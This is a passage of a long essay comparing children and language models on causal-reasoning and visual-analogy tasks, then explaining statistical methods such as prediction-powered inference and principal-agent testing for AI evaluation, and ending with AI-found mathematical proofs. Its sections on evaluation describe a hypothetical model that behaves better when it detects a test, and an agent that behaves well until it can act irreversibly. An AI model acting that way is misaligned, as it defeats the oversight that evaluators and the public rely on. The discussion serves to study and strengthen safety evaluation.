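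A preprint from earlier that year, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), gives another item. Someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and the options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. Standing the cup in the plant pot would protect the person's fingers. The models tended to choose the lid, which is often mentioned in the same sentence as coffee but would not protect the fingers.

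The human participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. The models received the problems as text. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so the psychologists asked them each question six times, once for every possible order, and averaged the scores.

| | Object that goes best (imitation) | Substitute tool (innovation) |
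|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing among three objects would be right 33 per cent of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse than that on the substitute tools, so it was favouring the wrong object, presumably because of a familiar association, as Gopnik's theory predicts.

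GPT-4 is a less clear case. It scored 9.3 points below the children, and the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, were 4.27 points for GPT-4 and 3.17 for the children. The standard error of the difference is therefore about

√(4.27² + 3.17²) ≈ 5.3 points,

which makes the gap about 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The calculation is rough, since the uncertainty for the children probably comes from differences between children and the uncertainty for GPT-4 from differences between questions. The gap between GPT-4 and the adults was nearly 20 points, or more than four standard errors. So even in 2023 the best model was clearly worse than adults, but only arguably worse than children. The preprint, which did not include GPT-4, had called the models "much less capable than both adults and children". The journal version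 drops the "much".

GPT-4 also complicates the reasoning behind the experiment. It was trained on images and text, then on human ratings, and Yiu and colleagues could not tell which of these had helped. Developers have since added training on tasks with checkable answers. If a current model picks the teapot, nobody can conclude that it learned to do so from text alone.

### A machine with a hidden rule

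The group's other main task uses a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on top of it. Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. Both the word and the machine are inventions, so participants cannot answer from memory, as they could if the question were about a light switch.

The machine can follow a disjunctive rule, under which any one blicket sets it off, or a conjunctive rule, under which it needs a combination of blickets. A belief about which kind of rule applies is called a causal overhypothesis. It is more abstract than a belief about a particular block, and a learner can apply it to a new machine with new blocks. For example, someone who knows that a machine needs two blocks has no reason to test them one at a time.

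Suppose there are three blocks, A, B and C, and the learner knows that two of them are blickets. There are three possible pairs and two possible rules, so there are six hypotheses. Psychologists measure what a test reveals in bits:

information gained = log₂(hypotheses before the test ÷ hypotheses after it)

Suppose the blickets are A and B. If the rule is disjunctive, A alone lights the machine. That leaves two hypotheses, a gain of about 1.58 bits, and testing B alone then gives the answer. If the rule is conjunctive, A alone does nothing. That leaves four hypotheses, a gain of only 0.58 bits. B alone also does nothing, which leaves three, and the learner must then test A and B together to get the answer. A learner who assumed that one blicket is always enough to light the machine would have wrongly ruled out both A and B after the first two tests.

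In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Gopnik and others used an on-screen version of the detector. Children first watched videos of two machines. Some saw evidence that such machines can follow either kind of rule, while the others saw evidence that fitted many explanations. They were then given a third machine and three objects whose colours and shapes differed from those in the videos, so that they could not go by appearance. They could move the objects around and press a "check" button to see what happened. Even four-year-olds worked out which objects were blickets and used them to make the machine go.

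In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), the group tested AI systems in the same virtual environment. The language models, which could not press any buttons, read descriptions of what the children had done, such as putting the blue and red blocks on the machine and seeing it light up. They then answered questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. Models from OpenAI and Google did not arrive at the right overhypotheses.

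Reinforcement-learning systems also struggled, even though they could act on the machine and had practised on every kind of rule beforehand. Gopnik considers such systems closer to children in principle because they learn by acting, but these results suggest that being able to act was not enough.

### When models choose their own tests

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game in which models could experiment. A model entered a command to put an object on the machine or take it off, and then received text showing whether the light was on. There were four or eight objects, including two blickets, and the model had up to 32 moves before it had to identify the blickets.

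The models, which included GPT-4o and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with conjunctive rules than with disjunctive ones. A simple program that always made the most informative move solved both kinds of puzzle every time, in a similar number of moves, so the conjunctive puzzles were not much harder in themselves. Some models explored so badly that they would have done better moving at random.

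When the researchers gave the models the program's evidence instead, all of them improved on the conjunctive puzzles, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. That model had sometimes been worse than random at exploring, so its difficulty was in collecting good evidence rather than interpreting it.

Adults also find conjunctive rules difficult. In earlier experiments by Gopnik and others, people saw evidence that a machine needed a combination of blocks, followed by ambiguous evidence about some new blocks. Four-year-olds applied the conjunctive rule to the new blocks, while adults still tended to assume that one block was enough. The models behaved like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this bias from text that adults wrote, which would fit Gopnik's view, since a cultural technology would pass on people's biases along with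 their knowledge.

The researchers call this speculation, and other evidence complicates it. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on 11 causal judgements. If either a burglar or the wind could have set off an alarm, for example, learning that it was windy should make a burglar less likely. People tend to lower their estimate of that likelihood too little. Most of the models did not share this bias and reasoned more strictly by rule than people did.

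GX-Chen and colleagues also found a way to improve the models' performance without retraining. They had a model list many hypotheses, gave them all equal weight, and told it to choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones, so its earlier failures did not show a fixed limit on what it could do.

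The most informative retest is in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), by Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" and used four objects, two of which worked the machine. They split 306 adults into three equal groups. One group chose their own tests, another watched a recording of somebody else's tests, and the third proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Under the conjunctive rule, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched and 12 per cent of those who proposed tests but saw somebody else's results.

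These results also bear on the 2022 comparison, in which children ran their own tests and language models read about them. Adults do considerably worse when they have to learn from another person's experiments, so this difference in procedure may explain some of the gap between the children and the models.

Six models ran their own tests in the new study. The scores below count a trial as correct only if the participant or model found both the objects and the rule.

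| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

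GPT-5 did better than the adults on both rules. In the conjunctive trials it got right, it also used slightly fewer tests, averaging 10.4 compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues say more cautiously that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on conjunctive rules. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. The six people in that group used fewer tests, 8.5 on average.

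In the study, GPT-5 tried things on an unfamiliar machine and worked out from the results how the machine operated. This counts against the unqualified claim that large models cannot learn by experimenting. But the machine existed in a very small world made of text, which is very different from a real kitchen that a child might explore. The study also did not include children, so it does not show how GPT-5 compares with a four-year-old.

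The experiment cannot show whether a model has goals of its own, because GPT-5 succeeded at finding out what the researchers told it to find out, while children often start playing with a new machine before anyone has asked them a question about it. Farrell and colleagues' definition of an agent includes setting new goals, and a score on a task set by someone else cannot test for that.

### Harder machines

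In the ordinary blicket task, the rule stays the same throughout. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the rule partway through, so the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to detect that what it had learned no longer held.

The researchers gave some agents a plan with four stages: try objects singly, try combinations, reflect on the evidence and verify the answer. Other agents had both the plan and monitors, in which a second, smaller model read the recent evidence and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly it suggested a particular surprise, such as a change of rule. If the score was 6 or more, the software added a new stage to the plan and told the agent to investigate. The four-stage plan accounted for 94 per cent of the improvement in accuracy, while the monitors helped by stopping the agent from settling on the old rule too early. Neither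 reliably helped when the order of the blocks mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

The idea that the rule might have changed came from the programmers, who had written a monitor for it in advance. This illustrates Gopnik's point quite well, because the agent needed people to supply the new idea before it could investigate. An agent that came up with the idea without a monitor would be stronger evidence of innovation.

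Other recent tests use situations where the obvious reading of the evidence is wrong. In one game in *CausalGame* (2026), an agent designs drones but sees only those that survive, so it gets no direct evidence about the faults that destroyed the rest. An agent can score well by luck, so the benchmark also assesses whether the reasoning behind a design was sound. None of the agents showed reliable causal thinking.

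*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026) separates fixing a system from understanding it. Its agents could experiment freely on a simulated biological network with a hidden fault, and had to diagnose the fault and find an intervention to restore the network to health. They could repair systems they could not correctly explain, and in some cases they had collected the evidence they needed but did not draw the right conclusion from it.

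That finding supports Gopnik's doubts about whether models seek the truth. It is less reassuring about dangerous agents, because Russell's argument requires a system to be effective at reaching its objective, and these agents were sometimes effective without having learned why their actions worked.

### Visual analogies

Gopnik's group has also tested models on pictures. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) showed participants an everyday object before and after a change. A toy might turn red, grow, rotate, flip over or be joined by an identical toy. Participants first identified the kind of change, such as a change in number. Those who got that right then said exactly how the object had changed, for example that one toy had become two. Finally, everyone saw a new object and chose which of three pictures showed it after the same change. Children as young as three can do this.

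The researchers tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models. The models were good at identifying the kind of change, and some were better than the children at recognising changes of colour and rotation. They were worse at specifying exactly how the object had changed, and worse still at applying the change to a new object. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models, did worse than the children on number and reflection. The models still had trouble when they were given the correct rule, so misreading the first pair of pictures was not the only cause of their failures.

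Yiu and colleagues also included trials in which nothing changed. Two of the models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, reported a change every time. The o1 model recognised that nothing had changed but sometimes failed to apply this to a new object.

Newer models vary a great deal on KiVA. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, ran 700 of the tasks and counted a model as successful only if it got every stage right. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 76.0 per cent, GPT-4o on 35.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30.7 per cent. With the original numbers of choices, guessing would succeed on

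1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36,

or about 3 per cent, so all three models were doing much better than chance. These figures are not directly comparable with the children's, because Yiu and colleagues scored each stage separately.

Das and colleagues raised Claude's low success rate to 51.0 per cent by adding written hints about the patterns in the pictures. Gemini's rate rose less, to 79.0 per cent.

Yiu and colleagues concluded that KiVA exposed the limits of training on flat images and text, but a 2025 competition gives a reason to doubt this. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes a specialised vision network that came second with 95.9 per cent accuracy. Flat pictures evidently contain enough information to solve such problems. But the network was built for this one kind of puzzle, while a three-year-old who gets the answer right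 can also do many other things.

### Leaked tests and unequal conditions

Once researchers describe a test on the internet, the description can end up in a model's training data. A model given a blicket detector task may therefore have been trained on papers about it, which the children taking the test have not read. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik saw this when some models cited the group's own blicket papers as the source of their answers.

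Leakage can explain a success much more easily than a failure, so this objection applies to GPT-5's success but much less to the failures of 2022 and 2023. Changing "blicket" to "nexiom" makes the task harder to recognise, but the description of a machine that responds to some combinations of objects is still familiar. GPT-5 could not have learned from any published paper which two of the four objects would work in a particular trial, so it still had to run tests. But it could have learned from the papers that such machines follow one of two kinds of rule, and how to tell the two apart. Children had to work out this overhypothesis for themselves.

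Das and colleagues likewise say they cannot rule out that KiVA was in the training data of the models they tested. Researchers can reduce this risk by inventing a new kind of machine for each study and keeping its rules private until they have tested the models.

Putting a child's task into words also changes it. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that can process images, points out that many earlier comparisons made this change. For instance, psychologists usually use picture books to test whether children understand other people's beliefs, while most tests of language models use only text. A written description can make a task easier by picking out the relevant objects and leaving out everything else in the room. It can also make the task harder, because a child can see a teapot's round bottom, whereas a model reading the word "teapot" has to supply that detail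 itself. The change may not have mattered much in the tool study, because Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik report that children could also solve the problems from a written description alone.

Researchers often also change the rules of a task. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses an enlarged blicket task to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The model must alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, which makes it easy to count how often it tries something that could prove its guess wrong. Kosoy's four-year-olds explored as they liked, so their results cannot be compared directly with the model's.

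The samples of children are small. The 42 children in the tool study were three to seven years old, and children change a lot between those ages. KiVA's 42 children answered ten problems each, two for each kind of change, or 84 answers per kind. If 80 per cent of them were correct, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, and probably more, because two answers from the same child are not independent. The researchers also left out any participant who failed a practice problem three times.

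GPT-5's 24 trials for each rule used only six different pairs of objects, with four attempts at each. Repeated attempts show how consistent the model is, but they can't replace new problems as a test of how far the ability extends.

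## Statistical and economic methods the engineering view has produced

Gopnik's group could test only a few dozen children at a time, and researchers in many fields are similarly limited because reliable measurements take time and money. A model can make thousands of predictions for almost nothing, but some of them will be wrong. Much of Jordan's recent work is about combining a few good measurements with many doubtful predictions, and getting trustworthy evidence from people who profit from the answer. These methods are the most concrete products of his view that AI needs statistics and economics as well as computing.

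### Correcting a model's predictions

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper that Jordan co-wrote, start with *n* cases that people have checked and a much larger number, *N*, that only a model has looked at. They average the model's predictions over the *N* unchecked cases, and then subtract the average error the model made on the *n* checked ones:

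estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃) − (1/n) Σ [f(X) − Y]

Here f(X) is the model's prediction for a case, Y is the true answer, and the tilde marks the unchecked cases. The variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is

σ²(f) / N + σ²(f − Y) / n

where σ²(f) is how much the predictions vary from case to case and σ²(f − Y) is how much the errors vary. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. If researchers used this method again and again, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value.

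Suppose a company wants to know what share of its letters are complaints. A model reads 10,000 letters and says yes for 62 per cent of them. People then read another 200, chosen at random, and compare their answers with the model's. It has wrongly called 14 letters complaints and missed 4 real ones, so on average it overstates the share by

(14 − 4) / 200 = 5 percentage points,

and the corrected estimate is 57 per cent. The variance of the errors is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875, which gives a margin of

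1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + 0.0875 / 200) ≈ 4.2 points.

| Evidence used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers alone | 62% | 61 to 63% |
| The 200 checked letters alone | 57% | 50 to 64% |
| Both, with the correction | 57% | 53 to 61% |

The model gives the right answer for 91 per cent of the letters, but an interval based on its answers alone is very narrow and in the wrong place. Running the model on another million letters would narrow that interval without moving it. The corrected interval is wider than the model's but much narrower than the one from the checked letters alone. Without the model, people would have had to read about 530 letters to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

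If the model's predictions were only weakly related to the truth, the correction would add noise. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the predictions by a number λ, which statisticians can set near zero when the model is poor. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the checked cases alone.

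The basic idea is older than machine learning. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for estimating an average is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. They extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The approach works with any model, even one whose internal workings are poorly understood, which supports Jordan's relaxed attitude to such systems.

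### AlphaFold and disordered proteins

Jordan's favourite example of the problem is AlphaFold. Some stretches of a protein, called disordered regions, have no fixed shape. Cells attach small chemical groups, such as phosphate, to certain sites on a protein, which can change what it does. Biologists wanted to know whether these modified sites are more common in disordered regions. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that many of these floppy strands seemed to be active, though one might expect evolution to make little use of them.

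The usual measure of such an association is the odds ratio,

[μ₁ / (1 − μ₁)] ÷ [μ₀ / (1 − μ₀)],

where μ₁ is the share of modified sites that lie in disordered regions and μ₀ is the same share for unmodified sites. A ratio of 1 means no association. An earlier team had calculated it for hundreds of thousands of sites by treating AlphaFold's predictions as if they were measurements.

Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 data points from that work for which they also had reliable labels. In each of 100 trials they kept a random sample of the labels, hid the rest, and compared three methods. Treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that was far too narrow and put the odds ratio much too high. Using the labelled sites alone often gave an interval that included 1, which was too wide to show which way the association went. The corrected intervals were narrower than those from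 the labels alone. With the correction, 316 labelled sites were enough to establish that the ratio was above 1, compared with 799 without AlphaFold. The biologists were therefore right that there was an association, but treating AlphaFold's predictions as measurements had exaggerated it.

The savings varied in the paper's other applications. Estimating how many galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images instead of 449, but answering a question about yeast genes took 764 labels instead of 900.

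Jordan's explanation is that AlphaFold's training data probably included few disordered proteins, since they are hard to crystallise and scientists had not studied them much. If he is right, the same problem could affect the correction. The guarantee assumes that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population, which Angelopoulos and colleagues ensured by choosing the labelled sites at random. But a laboratory usually has only the proteins that somebody managed to measure, and AlphaFold may be more accurate on those than on the rest. The paper extends the method to some situations in which the two groups differ, but researchers then need to know something about how they differ.

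In his 2025 paper, Jordan adds an economic argument. A supplier may deliberately slant a model's predictions, but has less reason to do so if it knows that buyers will check them against their own data. This is plausible as long as the supplier cannot tell which cases the buyer will check.

### Contracts that discourage bluffing

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, deal with suppliers who know more than the person testing their product. Their main example is a drug company and its regulator. A trial costs $10 million, and a drug that does nothing has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If approval brings in $1 billion, a company that knows its drug is worthless can still expect to make

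0.05 × $1,000 million − $10 million = $40 million

by submitting it. If approval were worth only $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average and would do better to stay at home. The same test therefore keeps out bluffers in a small market and attracts them in a large one. Suppose there are 20 worthless drugs for every good one, and good drugs pass 80 per cent of the time. Once the bluffers enter, about 56 per cent of the approved drugs will be worthless.

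Reducing the chance of a lucky pass to 1 per cent removes the gain, since 0.01 × $1,000 million is exactly the cost of the trial. In general, bluffing does not pay if the chance of a lucky pass is no more than

cost of the trial ÷ profit from approval.

The economist Tetenov had proposed a similar rule in 2016. Bates and colleagues made it more flexible by letting the regulator limit how much the company may earn, with a higher limit for stronger evidence. They call this arrangement a statistical contract. The company chooses from a menu of these licences before the trial, pays for the trial, and may then earn up to the amount its results justify.

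They describe the evidence with e-values. An e-value is a number E, calculated from the data and never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the product is worthless:

E[E] ≤ 1 when the product is worthless.

One can think of an e-value as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the claim that the product is worthless. If the claim is true, the bet does not make money on average. For example, if a worthless product has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, the bet could pay $20 for a pass and nothing for a failure, since the average payout would be 0.05 × $20 = $1. A large e-value is strong evidence against the claim, because a worthless product has at most a 5 per cent chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more.

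The theorem that connects e-values to incentives concerns a licence f, which gives the amount the company may earn for each possible result. Bluffing is unprofitable under every licence on the menu if and only if

f ÷ (cost of the trial)

is an e-value for every one of them. The proof takes one line. Bluffing is unprofitable when the average licence for a worthless product is no more than the cost of the trial, and dividing both sides by the cost gives the definition of an e-value. The same average therefore determines both whether the statistics are valid and whether a bluffer has a reason to enter, as *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) explains.

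If a trial costs $10 million, the 5 per cent test allows a licence worth up to $200 million (20 × $10 million), and a 1 per cent test allows one worth up to $1 billion. The regulator could also offer $100 million for a fairly good result and $1 billion for an excellent one. If a worthless drug has a 4 per cent chance of the first result and a 0.6 per cent chance of the second, its licence is worth an average of $4 million + $6 million = $10 million, which again equals the cost of the trial.

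Bates and colleagues also prove that these menus, and no others, give the regulator the best possible result in the worst case, where every applicant has a worthless product. In that case, any menu that attracts applicants does harm, while one that keeps them all out does none. The regulator does not need to know how profitable each drug would be, because each company uses its private knowledge to choose a suitable standard. A company with a good drug does best by choosing the 1 per cent test if its market is worth $1 billion, and the 5 per cent test if its market is worth $200 million.

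To see how real rules compare, Bates and colleagues simplified three ways the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might approve a drug. They assumed that trials cost $50 million and calculated what a company could expect to make by submitting a placebo.

| Rule | Chance a placebo passes | $1 billion market | $10 billion market | $100 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
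| One trial, stricter standard | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The loosest rule is less strict than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The calculations leave out lawsuits, reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage bluffing. Companies also seldom know that a drug is worthless. The table is therefore better evidence of the danger of loosening standards than of how many companies are bluffing now.

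### A market with three layers

The methods described so far deal with the quality of evidence, whereas Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, consider who benefits when companies sell data. Their model has a user, several platforms that provide services in return for the user's data, and a buyer of that data, such as an advertiser. Each platform decides how much random noise to add to the data before selling it. The noise protects the user's privacy but makes the data less valuable to the buyer.

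In the model, having more platforms compete for users helps the buyer and raises the total benefit to everyone, but it does not necessarily help the user. Banning the sale of data is best for the user only if every platform can cover its costs without selling any. If some cannot, a ban drives them out of the market, and the user is better off with a required minimum level of noise. The user does better still if the low-cost platforms are banned from selling data and the others are required to add noise.

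The result depends on a simplified model in which the user knows how much privacy each platform offers, and few real users do. But it shows why Jordan wants to study equilibria. It also illustrates Recht's objection, because a regulator who looked only at the total would approve of a change that did nothing for the user.

### Grading AI systems with other AI systems

AI safety researchers can use the statistical methods from Jordan's group, although Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" is a buzzword. These researchers often need to know how many of a model's answers are harmful, but people cannot read them all, so many researchers have another model, called a judge, grade them. This is the same problem as in the letters example, with the judge in place of the model that sorted the letters.

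Researchers commonly check that an LLM judge usually agrees with people and then treat its scores as correct. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that this produces too many false discoveries. For instance, a judge that gives slightly higher scores to long answers will make a wordier model look better, and collecting more scores from the same judge will make the difference look more certain. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with substantial agreement with human raters would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

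Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered inference to these comparisons. It requires at least 15 human labels, and he recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4. The squared correlation is about 0.67 in the letters example.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, tackle a question closer to certification, which is whether a model's failure rate is below some limit α. From a small set of human labels they estimate how often the judge catches a real failure (TPR) and how often it flags a good answer by mistake (FPR). A model exactly at the limit would then have

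FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

of its answers flagged. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and the judge catches only half of the failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good answers. A model at the limit would have 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.05 = 3.45 per cent of its answers flagged. If the judge flags 4 per cent, the model appears to be safely under the limit, but its true failure rate is about 6 per cent. Feng and colleagues then make the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. Their method is less sensitive than prediction-powered inference, but it tells the evaluator what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

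The amount of human work these corrections can save depends on the judge's accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can help more than doubling the number of human labels would. The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 right, the judge gets 85 right, and both are wrong on the same 5. They disagree on 15 questions, and the judge marks all 15 as the model's errors, but the model is right on 10 of them.

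This is a serious limit for safety testing, because the newest models are the ones people most need to test, and no better judge may exist. It may matter less when recognising a harmful answer is easier than producing a good one. But in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), better judges hardly helped. Human annotators had found ten harmful responses that an automated judge confidently passed. The researchers showed these to two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Ten responses is a small sample, but the result suggests that automated judges can miss the same harmful responses, in which case asking several of them is no substitute for asking people. People are not a perfect standard either, since the two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses they labelled.

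### Rare failures

Averages are most useful when failures are fairly common, but some of the failures safety researchers fear most are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a test would miss them. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a set of 313 prompts will produce no harmful answers 73 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts. A perfect score on 520 prompts shows only that the harm rate is probably below 1 in 174.

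A judge can easily read 3,000 answers, but people still have to find out what it misses. Suppose it wrongly passes one answer in 1,000 and otherwise makes no mistakes. If people check 200 answers, they have an 82 per cent chance of seeing none of its errors. The simple formula for the variance then sets σ²(f − Y) to zero, and the resulting interval is the same as it would be for a perfect judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide methods that avoid this approximation, but these cannot extract information about rare errors from a sample that contains none. Evaluators have to search for such errors deliberately, for example by checking more of the cases about which the judge was unsure, and then adjust for not having chosen those cases at random. That kind of search would still not find the confident misses in *Jev-as-a-Reward*.

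### Certifying AI products

Statistical contracts could help with Russell's proposal that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it. Suppose an evaluation costs a developer $10 million and the model would earn $10 billion if it passed. The developer will expect no profit from submitting a model it knows is unsafe if that model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. If "unsafe" means one harmful answer in 1,000 prompts, and one harmful answer fails the model, the evaluator needs about 6,900 prompts. The largest prompt set covered by *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* had 2,100. A regulator could also discourage developers from submitting unsafe models by charging more for the evaluation or by capping their earnings until there is more evidence.

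Contracts work best when the seller knows the truth and mainly wants money. For example, a company that sells access to a model could secretly switch its customers to a cheaper one. The company would know about the switch, and customers could keep testing the answers they received. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) cites contracts designed for this situation, with tests that remain valid however often the customer checks the results.

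The agentic-risk argument, however, concerns a developer who may sincerely believe that a dangerous system is safe, because no one knows that it learned a wrong objective in training. Such a developer is not bluffing and will submit the system under any contract that looks profitable, so only the test itself protects the public. A contract also deters bluffing only if its amounts make bluffing unprofitable, and a developer that expects to dominate an industry may value approval at far more than a regulator would guess.

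Developers can also train a model on questions like those in an evaluation, whereas a drug company cannot adjust a drug until it passes one particular trial by luck. Training this way makes the model more likely to pass than the regulator assumed, even if it is no safer in use. The e-value must average at most 1 for the unsafe models that developers actually submit, so regulators would need to keep the questions secret and replace them often.

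### Tests that do not resemble use

The statistical and economic guarantees both depend on the test being a fair sample of later use. If a model can detect when it is being tested and behaves better then, the checked and unchecked test answers can match perfectly and still misrepresent how the model behaves in use. Suppose 1 per cent of its answers are harmful in tests and 6 per cent in use. Prediction-powered inference will correct for the judge's errors and produce a valid interval around 1 per cent. Collecting more answers from the same test will narrow that interval without moving it towards 6 per cent.

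The assumption can also fail when developers use a judge to train the model it grades. Training rewards whatever the judge passes, including harmful answers it misses, so the model may produce more of them. The error rate measured before training would then be too low.

Jordan's advice to collect fresh measurements for each new question suggests a partial remedy. With customers' permission, a company could have people check a random sample of what its system does in real use, and keep checking as the system and its uses change. This would remove the difference between test and use for the period the sample covers. If an assistant gave bad medical advice in 6 per cent of conversations, the people checking would soon see examples and the company could correct the system. Sampling would work much less well for an agent that behaves properly until it has a chance to do something irreversible,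 because accurate checks before that moment would find nothing wrong.

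## What AI systems in use have shown

In late 2025, Gopnik told Tyler Cowen that she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Mathematics is an easier test, because discoveries there don't require a laboratory. It is also the field where models have achieved the most since then.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

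ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Some of the zeros are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If none of them has a real part above some number *a*, the count of primes below *x* differs from the standard prediction by roughly *x*^*a* at most. Before October 2026, nobody had proved this for any *a* below 1. That month OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that *a* could be 7/8, and the new proof lowers it to 1/2, the lowest possible value. For *x* = 10^16, this reduces the largest possible error from roughly 10^14 to roughly 10^8.

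Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the logic. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

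### How many problems, and what kind

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems to be solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on about nine in ten. Successful attempts used about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

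Most of the models' results do not appear to be counterexamples, which a computer can look for by trying many numbers until one breaks a general claim. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted a similar share for the OpenAI release, 78 out of 372, though the two counts probably overlap.

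One of the OpenAI proofs also departs from the approach people had been trying. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to prove the same for fractions. The obvious plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a particular kind of formula, but nobody managed it. The model's proof does not use such a definition. A system that could only continue in the direction of earlier papers would have been more likely to keep trying that plan.

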